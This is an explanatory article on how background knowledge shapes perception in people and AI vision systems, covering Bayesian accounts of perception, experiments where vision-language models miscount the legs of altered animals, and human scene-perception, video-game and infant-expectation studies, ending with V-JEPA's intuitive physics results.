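# Background knowledge and common-sense expectations in human and AI vision

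## What does it mean to use background knowledge when looking at an image?

Prior knowledge in vision is what a viewer expects of the world before looking at a particular image, such as where objects are usually found, how big they are, and how many legs a dog has. Each of these expectations is called a prior, and it can be inborn or learned. People use priors whenever they look at something, mostly without noticing. Computer vision systems also learn priors from large collections of images and text, but they do not always learn the same ones as people or use them in the same way.

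The target object is whatever the viewer wants to identify, count or describe. Its context is everything else in the image, including the other objects, the layout and the background. The background is the part of the image behind and around the target object.

*Using the Forest*, a computer-vision paper on detecting objects with the help of the whole scene, illustrates how much a viewer can get from context. It shows the same black blob in several surroundings. On a table, the blob looks like a plate or a bottle; elsewhere it looks like a mobile phone, a pedestrian, a car or a shoe. The viewer sees it differently each time because they know which objects tend to appear in each kind of scene.

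The same kind of knowledge can mislead. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one leg to pictures of familiar animals, producing five-legged mammals and three-legged birds. Pictures like these, made or edited to contradict common knowledge, are called counterfactual images. They then asked five leading vision-language models (VLMs) of the time to count the legs. A VLM joins a language model to an image encoder so that it can answer questions about images in words. All five had counted correctly on unaltered pictures, but they were right only about 2% of the time on the altered animals. Knowing that pumas have four legs is very useful when one has barely glimpsed a puma, but it can lead to the wrong answer when five legs are in plain view.

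### Perception as inference

The idea that seeing involves guessing goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, a German physicist and physiologist who described perception as unconscious inference in 1867. *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference* (Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille, 2004) explains his reasoning with a cylinder. A strongly curved cylinder seen from high up can cast the same image on the retina as a flatter one seen from lower down, or a concave surface seen from yet another angle, so the image alone doesn't determine the shape. Helmholtz proposed that the visual system automatically resolves this ambiguity using built-in knowledge of scenes and of how images form. People assume, for instance, that light comes from above, which biases their judgement of whether a surface bulges outward or inward.

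Bayesian statistics makes this idea precise. The observer starts with a prior probability for each thing the scene might contain. Each possibility also has a likelihood, which is the probability that it would produce the image at hand. The prior times the likelihood is proportional to the posterior, the probability of that possibility given the image. The term "likelihood" is easy to misread, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls it unfortunate. The likelihood for a drill is how often a drill looks like a certain smudge, not how often that smudge turns out to be a drill.

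With only two candidates, the rule is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio states how many times more probable the image is under one candidate than under the other.

Suppose a blurred photograph of a bathroom shows a pistol-shaped object beside the sink, which is either a hair dryer or a power drill. Suppose also that such an object in a bathroom is a hair dryer 95% of the time, and that half of hair dryers and 60% of drills would produce a blurred shape like this one. The shape then favours the drill slightly, by 1.2 to 1. But of 1,000 bathroom photographs with such an object, 950 would contain a hair dryer and 50 a drill, so the shape would appear 475 times with a hair dryer and 30 times with a drill. The probability that the object is a drill is therefore 30 out of 505, or about 6%.

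If the photograph is instead sharp and shows a chuck and a drill bit, the shape might favour a drill by 100 to 1. The odds then become 100 to 19 in favour of a drill, which raises its probability to about 84%. The expectation is as strong as before, but the evidence now outweighs it. The observer should say "drill" whenever the view favours a drill by more than 19 to 1, even though a drill is unusual in a bathroom.

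The 95 to 5 odds are a prior about the object, given the room. The picture shows the room, but the knowledge that bathrooms contain hair dryers comes from outside the picture. If the same smudge appeared in a workshop where the odds were reversed, the probability of a drill would be about 96%. The multiplication also assumes that the shape is equally informative in every room. If steam tended to hide drill bits, the factor of 1.2 would no longer be right for bathrooms.

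How an observer should treat the 6% depends on the task. Kersten and colleagues distinguish an observer who picks the most probable interpretation from one who also weighs how bad each possible mistake would be. A person can safely write "hair dryer" when captioning holiday photographs, but has reason to look again before handing the object to a small child.

An ideal observer in this sense makes the best guesses on average across all the images it is given, but it still gets some wrong. Kersten and colleagues note that it may even "see" illusions. A wrong answer about an unusual image therefore doesn't prove a defect unless the image was clear enough to settle the question. Kersten and colleagues expect human vision to fall short of the ideal because of its biological limits, but they consider the ideal observer a surprisingly effective first approximation to what people do.

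### Three ways to miss the right answer

A vision system can differ from this observer because it lacks the prior. Without information about what bathrooms usually contain, it starts from even odds, and the smudge alone then makes "drill" the better guess. It still identifies the object correctly in the sharp photograph. A missing prior therefore causes errors on small, blurred or half-hidden objects, and a test that uses only clear pictures will not reveal it.

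A different system has the prior but gives it too much weight. If it counts the 19 to 1 odds against the drill twice, it starts at 361 to 1. It does well enough on the smudge, but in the sharp photograph it still gives the drill a probability of only 22% and reports a hair dryer.

| Probability given to "drill" | Blurred view (1.2 to 1) | Clear view (100 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Observer who follows Bayes' rule | 6% | 84% |
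| System without the prior | 55% | 99% |
| System that counts the prior twice | 0.3% | 22% |

The five-legged puma looks like a case of this second fault. So do the results of *CounterCount* (2026), which pairs ordinary images with counterfactual ones. Its 16 VLMs fell from 91.6% correct on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the counterfactual ones, mostly because they gave the usual number, while people's accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Since people could count the parts, the evidence was in the images.

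But a system may also give the usual answer because it extracts too little evidence from the image. If it extracted evidence of only 10 to 1 in favor of the drill from the sharp photograph, it would give the drill a probability of 34%, even if it applied Bayes' rule correctly. We can't determine which of these causes is responsible from the answer alone.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, found a way to separate weight from evidence in a related problem. They gave four small open VLMs an image and a passage that contradicted it, such as a clear blue sky and a description of an overcast grey one, and asked for the colour of the sky. They gradually blurred the image and replaced more and more of the passage's words at random. The models shifted towards the passage's answer when the image was blurred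 and towards the image's answer when the text was garbled.

To explain the shifts they used Bayes' rule in logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum:

preference = prior + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence)

The prior is the model's leaning when given only the question. Showing the model only the passage or only the image shows how far each shifts that leaning. When both weights equal one, the formula is Bayes' rule. Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases with at most one source degraded, then predicted new cases with both degraded. The formula accounted for 80 to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in the fourth. A rival rule, in which the model follows only the source it is more confident in, did clearly worse.

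Two of the models, Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, gave the image more weight than the text. They could still give the passage's answer, because the passage stated it outright and so supplied stronger evidence than an image the model had to interpret. A model that follows the text is therefore not necessarily giving it too much weight. Qwen3.5-4B gave the prior only about 0.5 to 0.7 of the weight that Bayes' rule requires.

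That last result may not apply to the puma, because the text in these trials was a passage given to the model, which is different from the model's stored knowledge of the world. Barua and colleagues show that the weights can be measured, but they did not vary the priors independently and do not claim that the models reason optimally.

The remaining fault is poor control over when to use background knowledge. A person can say what colour a strawberry in a picture is without relying on expectation, and can also say what colour strawberries usually are without relying on the picture. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) asks VLMs both questions about recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and analyses the cases in which a model answers both correctly. Models can therefore sometimes switch between the image and the expectation, but they don't do so reliably. In *Seeing or Knowing?*,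 Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example of one model failing in both directions. When told to consider only the image, it said an altered horse had the usual four legs. When told to ignore the image and name the usual colour of a watermelon's rind, it answered "red", the colour in the doctored picture. Weakening the prior across the board would help with the first error but not the second.

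Background knowledge doesn't always change what people see. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2012), in *Unconscious Inferences*, points out that an optical illusion persists even for viewers who know it is an illusion. Still, a viewer who has measured two lines that look unequal can report that they are equal. Models have to be compared with what people can report, since nobody has access to how an image looks to a model, if it looks like anything.

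### How the models learn, and where their expectations come from

An image classifier is a network that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. It converts the image's pixel values into a probability for each label through many layers of arithmetic. In training, the network receives an image already labeled, for example, "drill", and a program measures how little probability the network gave that label. The program then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers that control its arithmetic, to make "drill" more probable, and repeats the process over a very large number of images. The label does not mark which pixels show the drill, so the weights can come to reflect anything in the picture that helps predict the label, including a workbench.

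A classifier trained in this way learns to estimate the posterior directly, for a world where objects and surroundings occur together as they do in its training images. The same weights encode the prior and process the evidence in the image, so a user can't look up or switch off a separate entry such as "95 to 5 in bathrooms". This is one reason a prior can be hard to remove.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, doesn't use a fixed list of categories. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector, a long row of numbers. CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. In each step, the training program takes a large batch of images and captions and adjusts both encoders so that each image's vector moves closer to that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions. To classify a new photograph, a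 user writes candidate captions such as "a photo of a drill" and "a photo of a hair dryer" and picks the one whose vector is closest to the photograph's. The training rewards anything that is enough to identify the right caption, so the encoders rarely have to capture details such as how many legs a dog has. They can match "our dog at the beach" to its photograph by the dog, the sand or both.

A VLM typically puts an encoder of this sort in front of a language model. Li and colleagues describe the usual design, in which the vision encoder, often CLIP or its relative SigLIP, cuts the image into patches and produces a vector for each. A projector, often just a few small network layers, converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted patches and the user's question as one sequence and generates its answer by adding a likely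 continuation at each step.

That continuation can draw on expectations from two sources. The vision encoder learned from images in which nearly every dog had four legs. The language model learned from trillions of pieces of text, far more than the paired images and text later used to train it to work with the encoder, and it can complete "a dog has … legs" without a picture. An expectation that a VLM takes from text, or from the wording of the question, is called a language prior. Some developers train on text and images together from the start, which Vo and colleagues call early fusion, but these models still learn from a great deal of text about how things look.

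It is hard to tell which of the two causes a given mistake. When Vo and colleagues added the subject's name to each counterfactual image, for example "Adidas" to a logo with a fourth stripe, counting accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points. They take this as confirmation that the bias comes from text. The result gives that view some support, but an encoder that learned from captions may itself connect the written name with the usual three stripes.

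## What do people bring to an image that is not in it?

People bring both general and specific expectations to an image. Some, such as how light falls on surfaces, apply to almost any picture. Others are about particular objects, for example that fire hydrants stand on pavements or that keys open doors. Psychologists study both kinds in much the same way. They make an image in which the expectation is wrong or useless, then measure how much worse people do with it.

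### Light from above and two-tone images

A grey disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below, because both would produce the same image. Most people see a bump, but if they turn the page upside down, they see a dent. Lunar craters also often look like domes when a photograph of them is turned upside down.

The likelihood ratio in the odds formula is 1 here, so the shading doesn't favor either shape and the answer depends only on the prior. If light came from above nine times out of ten, and bumps and dents were equally common, the disc would have a 90% chance of being a bump. The assumption that light comes from above works well under the sun and most lamps.

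Mooney images, named after the psychologist Craig Mooney, depend on much more specific knowledge. To make one, a researcher typically blurs a photograph and turns each pixel black or white depending on its brightness. Shadow borders then look just like object borders, and someone who has never seen the photograph may see only blotches. After looking at the original for a few seconds, the same person sees the dog or the face in the two-tone version, and usually can't go back to seeing blotches.

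The two-tone image has not changed, so the difference must come from what the viewer now knows. That knowledge seems to include more than the answer "dog", because the viewer can trace the animal's back across gaps where the image has no edge, which would be hard to do from the word alone.

### What belongs where

Most everyday images are easier to interpret than a Mooney image, but much in them is still ambiguous when an object is small or the viewer only glances at it. Knowledge of scenes helps in these cases. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, proposed that five relations between an object and its setting are enough to distinguish a well-formed scene from a jumble of objects. They illustrated each relation with a fire hydrant that violates it.

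| Relation | What people expect | Hydrant that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Objects rest on a surface | Floats in the air |
| Interposition | A solid object hides what is behind it | Has the building behind it showing through |
| Probability | Certain objects occur in certain scenes | Stands in a kitchen |
| Position | Objects have usual places within a scene | Stands on top of a mailbox in a street |
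| Size | Objects have familiar relative sizes | Is larger than a building |

Support and interposition come from physics, and a viewer could in principle check them without knowing what the object is. The other three require the viewer to recognise it. The division isn't perfectly clean, since the viewer has to tell a balloon from a hydrant to know whether it should be floating. Judging position also takes more information than judging probability. A viewer could tell from a list of the objects in the picture that a hydrant doesn't belong in a kitchen. But a street contains both hydrants and mailboxes, so noticing that one is in the wrong place requires seeing how the two are arranged.

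Melissa Võ, a psychologist who studies how people look at scenes, calls regularities of this kind "scene grammar". *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues, 2025) draws on her work and describes scenes as having semantic and syntactic regularities, and as harder to process when either kind is broken. Roughly, the semantics of a scene covers which objects belong in it and the syntax covers where they go. Biederman and colleagues instead counted position as semantic, because one has to know what a hydrant is before its place on a mailbox looks wrong.

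To test whether these relations affect recognition itself, Biederman and colleagues drew 42 objects on transparent sheets and laid them over 17 drawn settings, such as a kitchen, a farm and a street, to make 247 scenes. Each of 96 students read the name of an object and then saw a scene for 150 milliseconds, too short a time to move the eyes to a second spot. A tangle of random lines then replaced the scene, with a dot marking one location, and the student said whether the named object had been there.

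The students missed the object 45.0% of the time when it violated at least one relation, and 24.9% of the time when it violated none. But a student who says "no" to everything odd will miss many odd objects without seeing them any worse. Biederman and colleagues therefore also calculated d′ ("d-prime"), which combines the rate of correct "yes" answers (hits) with the rate of wrong ones (false alarms). A d′ of zero means that a person can't tell whether the object is there. The students' d′ was 1.62 for normal objects, and fell to 1.14 with one violation, 0.78 with two and 0.54 with three.

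Violating some relations lowered d′ more than violating others. After correcting for how large, central and camouflaged each object was, Biederman and colleagues obtained a d′ of 1.70 for normal objects, 1.42 for improbable ones, 1.24 for unsupported ones, 1.05 for those in the wrong position and 0.61 for those of the wrong size. Interposition violations did not lower d′. Judges had rated all the violations as about equally obvious, but Biederman and colleagues admit that such ratings can't guarantee equal strength, so this ranking is less certain than the overall effect of violations.

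The ranking was still evidence against a popular theory, which holds that the visual system first works out surfaces and depth, then identifies the objects, and only afterwards determines how they fit together. If that were right, a floating hydrant should disrupt recognition more than an oversized one, and a hydrant in a kitchen should disrupt it more than one on a mailbox, but neither happened.

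Only the object that didn't fit the scene was harder to detect. Students detected a hydrant standing normally on the pavement just as well when the street also contained something out of place, such as a giant floating sofa. If the sofa had prevented them from recognising the street, they should have found the hydrant harder to detect too. They apparently recognised the scene in time, and their knowledge of it then made it harder to detect the object that didn't fit.

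In a second experiment, 48 people knew in advance where to look and judged whether the object there violated any relation. They caught 88% of the violations and wrongly reported violations for 10.3% of the normal objects. They also reacted faster to an object that was both unsupported and improbable than to one that was only unsupported. If people always checked support first, the second violation would have saved them no time. Bar and Ullman (1996), in *Spatial context in recognition*, also found that people recognised individual objects faster and with fewer errors when the objects stood in proper spatial relations to one another.

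### How much does a fitting scene help?

Davenport (2005), in *Context in Object and Scene Perception*, reviews the experiments that followed and an earlier one by the psychologist Stephen Palmer. In 1975, Palmer showed people a scene and then briefly flashed a drawing of a single object. They identified the object most accurately when it fitted the scene (congruent), less accurately when they had seen no scene, and least accurately when it did not fit (incongruent).

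Jodi Davenport and Mary Potter tested the same idea in 2004 with colour photographs. They pasted a prominent object into each of 28 photographs and swapped the objects between pairs of scenes, so that a zebra stood in a living room and a sofa on the African plains. Twelve people saw each picture once, for 80 milliseconds. A mask of scrambled picture fragments followed immediately to cut short further processing, and the viewers then typed what the object was.

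They named 82% of the congruent objects correctly and 68% of the incongruent ones. Another twelve people named the setting in the same pictures instead, and were right 70% of the time when the object fitted and 54% of the time when it didn't. So putting a zebra in a living room makes both the zebra and the room harder to recognise. The effect remained when a further twelve people had to report both, with 69% correct for congruent pictures and 54% for incongruent ones.

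People who saw the objects alone on a white background named 91% of them, more than in either kind of scene, so these results don't show that a fitting scene is better than no scene. Davenport suggests that a lone object is easier to name because its outline is clear, which would mean the white background isn't a neutral baseline.

The benefit also depends on how hard the object is to see. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman tested people on objects about one degree of visual angle wide, roughly a little finger's width at arm's length. People named these objects 4.7 times as accurately when they saw the whole photograph as when they saw the object alone. For objects eight times as wide, they were only 1.1 times as accurate. Bayes' rule predicts the same pattern.

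### Better perception or better guessing?

The psychologists Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson questioned whether people in such experiments see congruent objects any better. Someone who has barely glimpsed a living room may say "yes" to "sofa" because living rooms have sofas. Davenport explains that Hollingworth and Henderson objected to how the 1982 experiment handled false alarms. People wrongly reported an absent object more often when it would have suited the scene, but Biederman and colleagues averaged these false alarms with the rarer ones for unsuitable objects before calculating d′.

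The effect of the averaging is easiest to see with invented numbers. The formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. Suppose that people correctly say "yes" to 75% of the congruent objects and 55% of the incongruent ones. When the named object is absent, they wrongly say "yes" 25% of the time if it suits the scene and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The average false-alarm rate is 17.5%, which gives a d′ of 1.6 for congruent objects and 1.1 for incongruent ones. If each hit rate goes with its own false-alarm rate instead, both values are about 1.4. The whole advantage came from the averaging.

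Hollingworth and Henderson repeated the experiment and found just this pattern. The advantage appeared when they averaged the false alarms and disappeared when they kept them separate. They then showed people a scene and asked which of two objects it had contained. Both objects suited the scene, or neither did, so knowing the scene didn't help people choose. People did no better when the objects suited the scene. Hollingworth and Henderson concluded that the visual system identifies objects without using knowledge about scenes.

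Davenport replies that their test may have favoured the incongruent objects. Whenever a scene contained an incongruent object, they asked about that object, whereas in an ordinary scene they could ask about any of several. They also showed the same objects and scenes repeatedly, which may have weakened the viewers' expectations. Finally, they used line drawings, in which people recognise objects and scenes less well than in colour photographs.

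Both sides accept that people favour likely answers. An observer who follows Bayes' rule will say "sofa" more often in living rooms, whether or not a sofa is there, and d′ is designed to discount that kind of shift. Equal d′ values are therefore compatible with the Bayesian account. The two sides disagree only about whether the expectation acts while people are still working out what they see, or afterwards, when they decide what to report.

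The typed answers in the 2004 study suggest that viewers rarely guessed from the scene alone. A viewer guessing that way would have typed "sofa" on seeing the zebra in the living room. Viewers made this kind of error once in 168 incongruent trials, and Davenport and Potter subtracted a correct answer to compensate. But counting these errors would not reveal guesses based on partial evidence. For example, someone who makes out an arctic landscape and a white blob might work out that the blob is probably an igloo.

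Davenport tested for such reasoning by showing the object and its scene separately. Sixteen people saw an object on a mottled pattern and a scene without the object, each for 80 milliseconds, with half a second between them. A person who reasons about the two afterwards should be able to combine them as well as if they had appeared together. But the scene made no difference. People named 64% of the objects correctly with a congruent scene and 63% with an incongruent one. Sixteen others saw the objects inside the scenes and named 65% correctly when the scene was congruent and 57% when it was incongruent. Davenport concludes that the effect arises during perception and not from conscious reasoning.

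That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment gives it only moderate support. When the scene and object appeared together, context had an effect only if that picture came before a picture of mottled noise, and it isn't obvious why unconscious inference should depend on the order. Moreover, Palmer's scenes helped even though they came before the objects. People may not have got enough information from an 80-millisecond glimpse of a masked scene to use it half a second later, consciously or not.

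The effect is better supported than this explanation of it. *Does object view influence the scene consistency effect?* (2015) describes another naming experiment in which people recognised objects more accurately when the background suited the object.

### The cost of improbable scenes

One way to avoid the guessing problem is to give people a task in which knowing the usual answer doesn't help. Greene, Botros and colleagues (2015) used such a task in *What you see is what you expect*, in the last of three experiments on photographs of improbable events, such as an underwater press conference. They collected 50 of these photographs and paired each with an ordinary one of similar style, content and structure. As far as they knew, all the photographs were real, which avoids a weakness of earlier studies, where the researchers had inserted the odd objects themselves.

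Greene and colleagues also checked whether the two sets differed in simple visual ways. They trained classifiers to tell the sets apart by colour, edges and overall layout, but these were right only 42 to 45% of the time, no better than chance. A classifier that used the internal features of a neural network reached 59%, still not significantly better than chance. Differences in clutter or colour alone are therefore unlikely to explain why the improbable photographs were harder.

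In the first experiment, ten people each saw 50 photographs for between 24 and 506 milliseconds and typed everything they had seen. Paid online workers then compared the descriptions with the photographs and rated the descriptions on a scale from 0 to 4. Descriptions of ordinary scenes averaged 1.88, and those of improbable scenes averaged 1.45. Participants mentioned 31% of the objects in the ordinary scenes and 22% in the improbable ones. In improbable scenes, 26% of the objects they named were not there, compared with 15% in ordinary scenes.

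Many of the errors replaced the unusual with the usual. One photograph showed two women in a restaurant sitting on toilets, with a sink for a table. Everyone who saw it wrote about a restaurant, and nobody mentioned the seats or the table. Someone who saw an urban pillow fight for 47 milliseconds described a riot. But not every mistake fits this pattern. One viewer described a row of Batmobiles driving down a road as a dead German shepherd.

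The workers also rated, from 0 to 3, how well each description captured what was odd about the scene, and the average rose from 0.12 at the shortest exposure to 2.06 at the longest. Even after half a second, only nine of the 50 improbable scenes received the top score. One of the researchers also described all the photographs after looking at them for as long as he liked, and the workers rated his descriptions of the improbable scenes at least as highly as those of the ordinary ones. People therefore need more time to see what is in unusual scenes, but the scenes are no harder to put into words.

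The second experiment measured that time. Participants classified each photograph as probable or improbable, and a program shortened the exposure after three correct answers in a row and lengthened it after each mistake. The 19 people in the analysis needed an average of 47 milliseconds for ordinary scenes and 135 for improbable ones. People who tend to answer "probable" when unsure would produce the same difference, since they are right about ordinary scenes at any exposure. Greene and colleagues still found a gap, 54 against 126 milliseconds, after removing the four participants who clearly tended to do this, but they acknowledge that they could not fully rule out bias.

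The third experiment used a much simpler task. People saw either a photograph or a scrambled version that looked like coloured noise, and had to say whether the image was intact. Images appeared for about 29 milliseconds on average, which kept the task difficult. People were better at telling ordinary scenes from noise than improbable ones (d′ of 2.21 against 1.78), even though knowing what restaurants usually contain doesn't help with this task. The difference appeared in 12 of the 13 people in the analysis.

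This is better evidence than the naming experiments that expectations affect perception itself. It also counts against the idea that people see unusual scenes as well as ordinary ones but forget them faster, since the viewers did not have to remember what the scenes contained. Greene and colleagues suggest that a rough first impression activates a stored template of a familiar scene, which then helps to refine the impression. They did not test this mechanism directly and studied only 13 people, so the explanation is more speculative than the finding.

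People's expectations, then, also mislead them, but mainly when they have only a glimpse of the image. The VLMs that gave the puma's leg count as four had the whole picture available when they answered.

### Removing expectations from a video game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured what many expectations contribute to a task that takes minutes, whereas recognition experiments measure what one expectation contributes to a single answer. They designed a simple game where the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and angry pink creatures, fetches a key and takes it to a door. They then redrew the game to remove one kind of visual knowledge at a time, without changing its underlying structure or the shortest route to the door.

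For each version, they recruited 120 new players online and told them only to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys. The table gives the averages.

| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Object meaning hidden: plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Object meaning reversed: for example, coins and ice cream replace the dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
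| Objects hidden: blocks as above, among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Affordances hidden: empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Similarity removed: as above, and every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Gravity changed: the whole screen turned by 90 degrees | about 3 | more than in the original |
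| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | more than in the original |
| All the visual knowledge about objects removed | 20 | 40 |

An affordance is an action that an object makes possible, such as standing on a platform or climbing a ladder. In the version that hides affordances, players can still recognise the key and the door, but they can't tell solid ground from empty space by looking. They can learn which texture is solid and then look for more of it. They can't do this in the next version, because no two platforms or ladders look the same.

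The players' routes show that they used the meaning of objects. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players reached the key first. Nobody had told either group that the door needed a key, so players of the original must have inferred it from the pictures. Players took 6.1 minutes when the pictures were misleading and 4.3 when there were none, so a wrong expectation slowed them more than having no expectation.

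Dubey and colleagues conclude that general priors, such as the expectation that distinct objects are worth exploring and that similar-looking things behave alike, matter more than specific knowledge about keys or ladders. They add that infants acquire these priors in roughly the order of their importance. The table supports this ranking less clearly than it seems to, because the versions of the game build on one another, and the time added by each change varies less than the totals suggest. Hiding what objects mean added 2.5 minutes to the original game, bringing it to 4.3, and also hiding the objects themselves with decoys added another 3.4. Hiding affordances added 2.9 minutes to the original, and also removing similarity added another 2.9.

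Removing all four kinds of knowledge at once slowed players by more than the sum of the separate delays. Adding those delays to the original 1.8 minutes gives 13.5 minutes, but players took 20. One kind of knowledge can probably stand in for another as long as some remain. A player who doesn't know what a block means can still see that it is a block, and one who can't recognise a ladder by its function can recognise it by its texture. With all four kinds missing, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, which makes the 20-minute average less reliable than the others.

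Redrawing a game may also make it more confusing to look at, regardless of what the player knows. To check for this, Dubey and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that starts without knowledge of the world and learns by trial and error which actions lead to a reward. The main game was too hard for the agent, so they built a smaller one. They first had 40 people play the small game, who finished in just under a minute with about 3,000 actions. Another 40 played a version with new textures that hid what things were, and they needed two minutes and about 6,500 actions. The agent took about 4 million actions on either version.

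They then removed object meaning, visible objects, affordances and similarity from the small game as well. The first three changes made no significant difference to the agent. This supports the view that people slow down because they lose their expectations, not because the screen is busier. The evidence is limited because each average covers only five successful runs of the agent, on an easier game than the one people played.

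Without visual similarity, the agent needed nearly twice as many actions. Dubey and colleagues attribute the increase to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image and so tends to treat a texture the same way wherever it appears. Even an agent that starts with no experience can therefore have a prior that its designers built into its network.

The agent's steadiness was hardly an advantage, because it needed more than a thousand times as many actions as people did in the original small game. But Dubey and colleagues also built a game in which human knowledge was a handicap. It showed a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space around them. All 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they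 did.

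## How much of people's everyday knowledge have models acquired?

Dubey and colleagues' agent needed over a thousand times as many actions as their human players, and researchers have often taken gaps like this as a sign that AI systems lack common sense. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, argued this using another video game, Frostbite, in which the player jumps across ice floes to build an igloo. After two hours of play, a neural network that learned by trial and error had reached less than 3.5% of a professional player's score, close to the score from random play. After 231 hours it had reached 46%. In an informal test, two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play, then matched or beat a human expert's average score within 20 minutes of practice.

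Lake and colleagues attribute the difference largely to "start-up software", abilities that appear early in childhood and speed up later learning. One is intuitive physics, which includes the expectation that objects continue to exist and don't pass through each other. Another is intuitive psychology, which lets a child watching someone play work out which objects are good from what the character seeks and avoids. People also build a model of how the game works that they can use for new goals. Someone who understands Frostbite can try to get the lowest possible score or die as quickly as possible, whereas the network would need substantial retraining to do either.

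A reviewer objected that comparing people with the network was unfair, because people come to the game with years of experience and the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. People never start from scratch, so a machine needs comparable prior knowledge from somewhere if it is to learn like a person.

In *Dark, Beyond Deep*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020) made a similar complaint about computer vision. Their example is a picture of a person, a dog, a kettle and a ketchup bottle. A viewer expects water to come out of the kettle and understands that someone stood the ketchup bottle upside down so that gravity would bring the sauce to the opening. The viewer also infers that there is a glass table under the dog, because otherwise the dog would be floating.

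Zhu and colleagues list five kinds of knowledge behind such inferences: functionality (what things are for), physics, intent, causality and utility (what people prefer). They call these the "dark matter" of vision because these factors explain why a scene looks as it does but don't appear in its pixels. In their view, vision research had focused on naming and locating objects and largely neglected all five.

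Both papers describe systems that are now old. Researchers have since tested newer models on much of what they described as missing, often with methods from infant research.

### What infants expect of objects

The idea of start-up software draws heavily on the work of the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. Her core knowledge hypothesis holds that people have a few specialised mental systems, innate or developed very early, for objects, space, number and other agents. The system for objects includes the principles of persistence (objects don't suddenly stop existing), solidity (they don't pass through one another) and continuity (they move along unbroken paths). According to Lake and colleagues, infants have these expectations at two months and possibly earlier. By about six months, they expect liquids, but not solid objects, to go through a barrier.

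Infants can't describe what they expect, so psychologists use a method called violation of expectation. They show an infant two scenes that differ in one respect, which makes one of them physically impossible. For instance, a ball rolls behind a screen, and when the screen drops, the ball is either there or gone. If infants look longer when the ball is gone, the psychologists infer that they were surprised and so had expected it to be there. Infants may also look longer at a scene because it is brighter or busier. Experimenters try to limit this by first showing similar scenes, without the violation, until the infants are used to them.

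The method needs no language and no training on the test itself, so it can also be used on models. In 2022, Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind used it on a model that had learned from simple animations to predict what would happen next. The model's prediction errors were larger for impossible events than for possible ones. However, the researchers gave the model the outline of each object, and similar models without separate representations of objects did much worse. The result supported the view that a learner needs some notion of objects before it can learn physics.

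### Measuring surprise in a video model

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a model from Meta with no built-in representation of objects. Its encoder turns video into vectors. During training, a program hides a large block of the picture throughout a clip, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the vectors for the hidden part from what remains visible. The program then adjusts the encoder and predictor to bring these estimates closer to the vectors that a slowly updated copy of the encoder produces from the full video. Because the model predicts vectors rather than pixels, it doesn't have to get every leaf on a tree right, and the encoder can discard unpredictable details.

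To measure surprise, Garrido and colleagues hid the future instead. V-JEPA received some frames, predicted the vectors for the next ones, and then processed what actually happened:

surprise = sum of |predicted value − actual value| over all entries of the vectors

Suppose the model predicts (2, 5) for a ball that has rolled behind a screen. If the ball comes out as expected, the actual vector might be (2, 4), which gives a surprise of 1. If it doesn't, the vector might be (7, 0), which gives a surprise of 10. "Surprise" is only a name for this number and implies nothing about what the model feels. V-JEPA gets a pair of videos right when its surprise is higher for the impossible one, so random guessing would get about 50% of pairs right.

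V-JEPA got 98% right on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, without any training on the task. On two other tests, GRASP and InfLevel, it got 66% and 62%. Untrained copies of the network were close to chance, so the improvement must have come from training on ordinary video. V-JEPA also did at least as well as online workers on every property in the IntPhys test set. VideoMAEv2, a model that predicts pixels, did little better than an untrained network. Two VLMs, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also did little better, but on a different task. VLMs produce words and no comparable prediction error, so Garrido and colleagues asked them which of the two videos was impossible.

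V-JEPA had learned some of the principles better than others. Smaller versions scored about 85% on permanence, continuity and constancy of shape in IntPhys. On GRASP they scored 98% on whether objects need support, but they were not reliably better than untrained networks on solidity and collisions. They also showed no reliable gain on solidity in InfLevel. These versions had learned that things don't vanish, but there is little sign they had learned that things can't pass through each other.

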